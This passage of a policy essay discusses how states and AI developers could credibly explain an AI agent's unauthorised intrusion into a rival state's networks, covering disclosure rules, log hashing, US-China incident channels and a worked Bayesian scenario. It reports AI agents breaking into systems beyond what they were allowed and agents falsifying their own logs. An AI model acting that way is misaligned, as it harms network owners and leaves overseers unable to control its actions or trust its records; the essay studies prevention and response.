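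Surveys of the public are an even weaker guide to how leaders would act. Respondents read a few paragraphs and answer within minutes, whereas a leader may have secret intelligence, advisers who disagree, and responsibility for the result. The public's view also depends partly on what leaders reveal. If a government keeps an intrusion secret or calls it an accident, voters may never demand retaliation. Public opinion matters more once the intrusion is public, because a leader who believes the developer's account may then have to defend restraint to people who doubt it.

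### The missing experiment and the missing players

No published wargame or survey appears to have kept an intrusion the same and varied only whether the AI agent had orders. In RAND's exercise, every group learned that the agents were acting independently, and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg compared machines with people. A survey could test this directly by describing an agent in a power grid that investigators have traced to a company in a rival state. Half the respondents would read the company's statement that nobody ordered the intrusion, and the other half would read that the company had not commented. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the effect of a denial, which was assumed in the earlier example using Bayes' rule.

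A survey could test the denial's effect fairly cheaply. Suppose the denial reduced the share of people who wanted to retaliate from 40 percent to 30. Researchers would need about 350 respondents in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A wargame produces one decision per team, so the same test would take 700 teams. With five players per team, that is 3,500 people, six times as many as played the nuclear game.

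Also, no published study of this kind appears to have had Chinese or Russian officials as players. The nuclear game included sessions in Thailand and Argentina, but its published results do not separate players by country. When Americans play Chinese leaders, as in the Hoover game, they can only act on what they think those leaders believe, so they might miss fears that seem obvious to Chinese leaders or imagine fears that those leaders don't have.

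AI models are a poor substitute for the missing players. Lamparth and colleagues had three models simulate the teams in their Taiwan game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the more advanced GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did. Those models are now old, but newer ones also behave oddly. Keating describes a King's College London study from February 2026 in which chatbots were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons, whereas most human teams in the nuclear game made some effort to avoid nuclear war.

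## How states and developers can explain an intrusion in time

Nobody has yet measured how far a developer's denial would calm a government, but one theory of why wars happen suggests it might not. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rivals often cannot settle a dispute just by telling each other the truth, because each knows things the other does not, each might gain by lying about them, and both know this. A denial that a liar could make just as easily therefore persuades mainly people who already trust the speaker.

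### What makes an explanation believable

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon described two ways for a government to make its threats more credible. It can take an expensive step in advance, such as moving troops, or commit itself publicly so that backing down later would be embarrassing. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to reassurance. He argued that Mikhail Gorbachev won Western trust in the late 1980s partly by making military cuts that an aggressive Soviet leader would have avoided.

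An action makes an explanation more credible only if a liar would lose more by taking it than an honest speaker would. A company covering for a spy agency could donate millions of dollars to a victim's cyber defence as easily as an honest company could. Stopping the agent is better evidence, because an honest developer would lose only a test, while a spy agency would lose its access to the network.

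| Step | Cost to an honest developer | Cost to a developer covering for a spy agency |
|---|---|---|
| Denying that anyone ordered the intrusion | Almost nothing | Almost nothing unless someone exposes the lie |
| Stopping the agent | An interrupted test | The agency's access |
| Opening the logs | Trade secrets and evidence for lawsuits | Exposure, or the work of a convincing forgery |
| Admitting inspectors | The same, plus a security risk | A high risk that staff or records reveal the order |

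If the agency says it has stopped the agent, the target state can check by watching whether the agent's activity on its network ends. Some doubt would remain, because the agency might already have copied what it wanted or have another way in.

Logs are more informative but easier to fake. Developers can partly remedy this by depositing a hash of each log with an outside body while the agent is still running. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. If the developer later opened the logs to examiners, they could recompute the hashes and check whether anyone had rewritten the logs after the intrusion came to light. Hashes would not reveal a spoken order, and they would not help if an agent had falsified the log while writing it, which METR found some of OpenAI's agents doing. Just Security has recommended tamper-proof logs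 for American companies that run AI cyber operations on the government's behalf. AI companies also need them for ordinary tests, which produced the accidents of 2026.

Companies will reasonably object that logs contain trade secrets and that an inspector from a rival state might be a spy. The developer could instead admit examiners from a third country and show them only the records of the run in question. OpenAI accepted something similar when it let METR study the Hugging Face intrusion, but the two agreed on the questions in advance, and a suspicious government would want to choose some of the questions itself.

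Executives can also accept some public discomfort. OpenAI's Jason Kwon flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry, though Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Sam Altman's absence spared the company some of the publicity. The hearing probably helped repair relations with Australia, but it would do less to convince a rival state, because a company with a cover story could also send an executive to apologize.

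### How quickly developers have to tell anyone

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published rules for reporting its models' misbehaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. The company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. They have no fixed timetable, according to *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* (Gulf News).

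OpenAI acknowledged in The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slow track. An intrusion by an agent into a foreign ministry or power grid would too, almost by definition. The firm deadlines apply to the cases least likely to alarm a government, and even those deadlines are slow for a crisis. If the six-day period started on a Friday, OpenAI could publish ten days later and still meet its target.

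Delaying publication can be justified because an early announcement could lead other attackers to a flaw the victim has not repaired. But the victim can receive a private warning long before the public does. OpenAI allows for an initial notice while an investigation continues, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company had learned to make sure several parts of a government hear about an incident. Information Age reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by early October.

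The rules are voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. It had not disclosed its agents' takeover of the German wiki because it did not consider that a security incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Such delays make an explanation less credible as well as late, because a rival would give little weight to an admission that came only after exposure.

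India's cyber-response agency, CERT-In, now wants developers to report any unauthorised activity by their agents immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. Since 2022 India has required organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them, but none of the Indian victims had noticed the agents, so only the developers could have reported the intrusions. CERT-In also found that some victims were attacked again within days because they had not fully repaired their systems, so early notice is useful even if nobody doubts the developer's motives.

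Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, alongside its review of the Medicare break-in and its planned law on AI standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a rule. They risk little by saying so, but a legal duty would make their notices more useful to a suspicious government. If the law punished late or false reports, a company would risk more by lying, and the absence of a report would be stronger evidence than it is now that the company knew of no incident.

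Existing rules leave large gaps. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But those reports go to European regulators, so they would not help a ministry in Beijing or Delhi. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also observed that the German wiki incident did not clearly fit either category.

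In the United States, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the Hugging Face case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents concentrates on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an agent quietly reading a foreign government's files might not qualify. In September OpenAI was still working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until such a system exists, the developer's home state may first learn of an intrusion when the affected government complains.

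A useful first notice would be short. It would tell the victim when the agent arrived, whether it is still running, which accounts and machines it used, and which passwords it took. It would also name a contact who can stop the agent and state plainly what the developer has not yet established. The Institute for Security and Technology found that disclosures in the summer of 2026 varied widely in detail and asked what a standard form should contain. A standard form would help officials recognise an intrusion notice, and might have made Services Australia less likely to treat OpenAI's email as a routine report of a software flaw.

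Lawyers may still advise a company to say nothing, because a notice can become evidence in a lawsuit. American aviation regulators face a similar problem with pilots, and they waive penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. A government could offer developers similar protection for an early notice while leaving them liable for the damage. The notice would then be somewhat less convincing, because the developer would risk less by sending it, but it would still be more useful than a more convincing one that arrives after the air force has gone on alert.

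### The incident channel between the United States and China

A company's notice to the operator of a rival state's power grid might never reach the people deciding whether to retaliate. Governments can reach each other's leaders faster if they know what to say.

American and Chinese officials have been trying to set up a channel for AI emergencies since a summit at Woodside, California, in 2023. Talks began in Switzerland the next year and went badly. Four attendees said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

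Real accidents seem to have made the subject a more practical concern. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a leading Beijing university, wrote that the Hugging Face case showed why sustained communication had become more vital. China also has its own accidents to explain. The Indian Express lists Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, among the companies that have reported misbehaving models months late. In September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a mutual notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026).

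Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit later that month. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's State Council used nearly the same words but kept "AI" (both statements are quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

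Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel would be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be likely to trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

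Chan's threshold would keep trivial cases out of the channel, but it would also exclude the hypothetical grid intrusion until the power failed. The target state may misread an agent that has entered a grid even if it hasn't damaged anything. Triolo's threshold would cover that case but would also produce many reports about obscure statistics websites. A better test might combine the two, with a low threshold for anything that touches a power grid, a military network or a central bank, and a high one elsewhere. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argued that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

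Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a company's home government learns of an incident late and has nothing to pass on until then. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese network in July 2026, the US government could not have volunteered an explanation for the first nine days, because OpenAI itself did not know.

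The target state could instead ask first whether an intruder belongs to anyone in the other country. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so the home state could contact all of its own within hours. The target would have to share some evidence, but private set intersection could limit how much it revealed. With this technique, two parties each enter a list, such as stolen passwords or network addresses, and learn only which items appear on both. Exchanging hashes of the addresses would be less safe, because the older internet numbering system has only about 4.3 billion addresses and a computer can quickly hash every one and look for matches.

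Another worry is that a government could use the channel to pass off its own operations as accidents. The American memorandum of August 2026 on private cyber operations strengthens this worry. Just Security proposed that the government tell congressional committees when an AI operation exceeds its limits, and be as open with the public as possible. A notice to the affected country would do more to prevent a crisis, although it might expose the operation.

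A channel can't prevent such lies, but it can make them riskier, because a government caught lying would lose the use of the channel for the next real accident. This is Fearon's second kind of cost, and it works only if both governments expect to need the channel again. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* described the realistic aim as somewhere "to report an incident and be believed". The summit established, at most, somewhere to report an incident.

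Politics also limits how much either side will share. After the summit, Trump said that the United States was ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A notice need not reveal how a model was built, but his position may make officials cautious about releasing logs. Triolo thought the channel could survive tension if both sides protected sensitive information.

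Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures. Trump spoke of agreed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). None of these accounts shows that an official would know whom to call to report an incident.

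### The record of hotlines

Hotlines have worked when both sides wanted to explain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship Liberty, and the US Navy launched aircraft from its carriers. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack, so that Soviet leaders would not mistake them for an American intervention. The message was simple and came from the government that had sent the aircraft, early enough that it could affect how Moscow interpreted the flights.

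In 1971 the two countries went further and agreed to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement is a useful model for AI incidents because it obliges the state that notices interference to report it, whoever caused it.

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three ways to communicate about cyber incidents. Their technical agencies would exchange information about malicious software, officials could send urgent questions through the centres that already handled nuclear notifications around the clock, and a direct telephone line would connect senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin. In October 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear notification centres to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.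 Russia received the warning, but the two governments still disagreed about the facts, and Russia went on denying that it had interfered.

China has sometimes declined to talk. In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China expressed regret and said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. The United States called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down on 4 February. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused and later said that Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

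The Chinese balloon is an uncomfortable precedent for a developer's denial. Washington rejected China's explanation, and was probably right about the balloon's purpose. But the Pentagon later assessed that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country, and some American officials came to think the wind had carried it off its intended route, as China had said. Like Kennedy's explanation of the first stray U-2, China's account may have been right about the accident and misleading about the mission. Americans who disbelieved what China said about the mission had little reason to believe what it said about the wind.

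A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official on Asia, said in 2021 that an earlier hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. The memorandum on military crisis communications that the two countries agreed to sign in September 2026 might help, particularly if it names duty officers and commits each side to reply within a set time. But China has suspended military talks before, most notably after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. If politicians can suspend a channel to express anger, it may be unavailable when it is most needed. A separate technical link between cyber-response agencies would be easier to keep open because using it would look less like a concession.

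### Reassuring the public

A government that has explained an intrusion to its rival may still have to explain it at home. The United States had some practice at this between 11 and 17 November 2026, when outages struck Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI or a foreign enemy was behind them. The Associated Press reported in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes" (November 2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

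The most persuasive statements gave a cause. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair software flaws, many of which AI had found. This explanation was easier to believe than a general assurance because it was mildly embarrassing for an agency that advises others on security. It also gave sceptics something specific to check. Officials were wise to say there was "no evidence of an attack" rather than "no attack", because they could support only the weaker claim.

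The same method would be harder to use after an intrusion. In November there was apparently no intruder to explain, and the audience was mainly Americans waiting for flights and email to resume. If a foreign company's agent had been in the grid, officials would have had to admit it was there and explain why they did not consider it an attack. They might prefer to keep quiet, but if the news leaked first, their silence would look like concealment.

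Public statements also reach the rival. A minister who calls an intrusion an attack before the investigation ends makes it harder to accept an innocent explanation later. It would be safer to announce the facts, say that the cause is unknown, and describe any military alert as a precaution.

### Wider proposals

An arrangement between Washington and Beijing would not cover an Indian ministry or a British government test. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in "We need to draw a line in the sand" (November 2026) that Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so an agreement there would reach most of the relevant governments, but those same members are unlikely to agree to strict terms. Even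 a modest agreement could be useful if every member named an office to receive notices about agents at any hour.

Agent identifiers would address the problem earlier. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching identifying information to individual AI systems so that people who deal with one can find out what it is and, if necessary, investigate an incident. A developer could have its agents sign their web requests with a secret key. Outsiders could copy the "oai" tags that Transluce found on requests to the Education Department's website, but they could not copy such a signature without stealing the key.

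Signed identifiers would help most with ordinary agents that openly enter the wrong network by mistake. Spies would not sign their agents, and a signature would probably not have survived the web archives and borrowed machines through which OpenAI's stray agents reached other networks. A missing signature would therefore prove nothing. A valid one would show whose agent it was, but not whether someone had ordered it to enter.

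Players in RAND's game wanted a back channel to Beijing, and unofficial contacts already exist. Researchers at Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have held talks on AI and security since 2019. Academics cannot speak for their governments, which is a serious weakness in an emergency but also lets them say things that officials cannot. Someone who has met the other side's engineers for years may be able to vouch for an explanation that ministers would otherwise dismiss. These contacts need to be built in calm times because that trust takes time to develop.

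### The power grid, hour by hour

In the opening hypothetical, a grid operator found an agent in its network during a tense week and traced it to a company in a rival state. The table gives two timelines for this accident. In the right-hand column, the two states have a staffed channel, the home state can order developers to search their records, and the company has been depositing hashes of its logs. The times are illustrative, and those on the right are optimistic.

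| Hour | Without these arrangements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator finds the agent and starts isolating systems | The same |
| 2 | Engineers trace it to the rival's AI company | The same; the target state sends an inquiry through the channel |
| 4 | The target state puts its air force on alert | It does the same, but tells the rival that the alert is a precaution |
| 6 | The rival sees an alert with no apparent cause and raises its own | The company finds a match and stops the agent; the operator sees the activity end |
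| 8 | The company reads about the accusation and begins a search | The company sends a first notice; the operator replaces the stolen passwords |
| 12 | Ministers discuss retaliation without an explanation | Examiners from a third country start reading the logs |
| 24 | The company confirms the agent is its own and denies that anyone ordered the intrusion | The examiners report when the grid first appears in the run and whether the hashes match |

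In the earlier calculations, the suspicious government initially put the probability that somebody had ordered the intrusion at 80 percent, and a bare denial lowered it to 73 percent. In a crisis, the government would retaliate if that probability was above 40 percent, so the denial at hour 24 in the middle column would not change its decision.

Suppose an honest developer has a 95 percent chance of stopping its agent within hours, and a dishonest one with a cover story has a 60 percent chance. Suppose also that the honest developer has a 60 percent chance of opening its logs and passing the examination, and the dishonest one has a 10 percent chance. If the two steps are independent evidence, the government's belief changes as follows.

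| Evidence so far | Belief that the intrusion was ordered | Threshold for retaliating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 73% | 40% | Retaliates |
| Denial, and the agent stops | 63% | 67% | Holds back |
| Denial, the agent stops, and the logs pass | 22% | 67% | Holds back |

Stopping the agent is only weak evidence of innocence, but it also makes waiting safer. The threshold in the second row assumes that the loss from failing to respond to a real attack falls from 120 to 40 once the agent has gone and the operator has changed its passwords. With the loss from retaliating wrongly still at 80, the threshold rises to 67 percent. The government still thinks the company is probably lying, but its confidence is just below the threshold, so it holds back.

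But if the company refused to open its logs or failed the examination, the government's belief would rise from 63 percent to 79 percent, and the government would retaliate after all. An honest company might well refuse because it has valuable trade secrets. The two governments would therefore have to agree before a crisis on what examiners may see, so that a company protecting those secrets does not appear to be protecting a spy.

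The match at hour 6 is the hardest entry to achieve. OpenAI took nine days to find its match with Hugging Face. An inquiry that included a stolen password or a network address would narrow the search, but only if the company kept searchable records and its own staff had run the agent. If a foreign customer had run an open-weight model, the home state would ask its developers and find nothing, and the target state might think that answer was a lie.

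For some networks, even six hours would be too long. If the agent were in a system that warns of nuclear attack, leaders might have only minutes, time only for a call in which one assured the other that no attack was under way. The target would again have to judge a bare denial, along with whatever it could see of the other side's missiles and aircraft.
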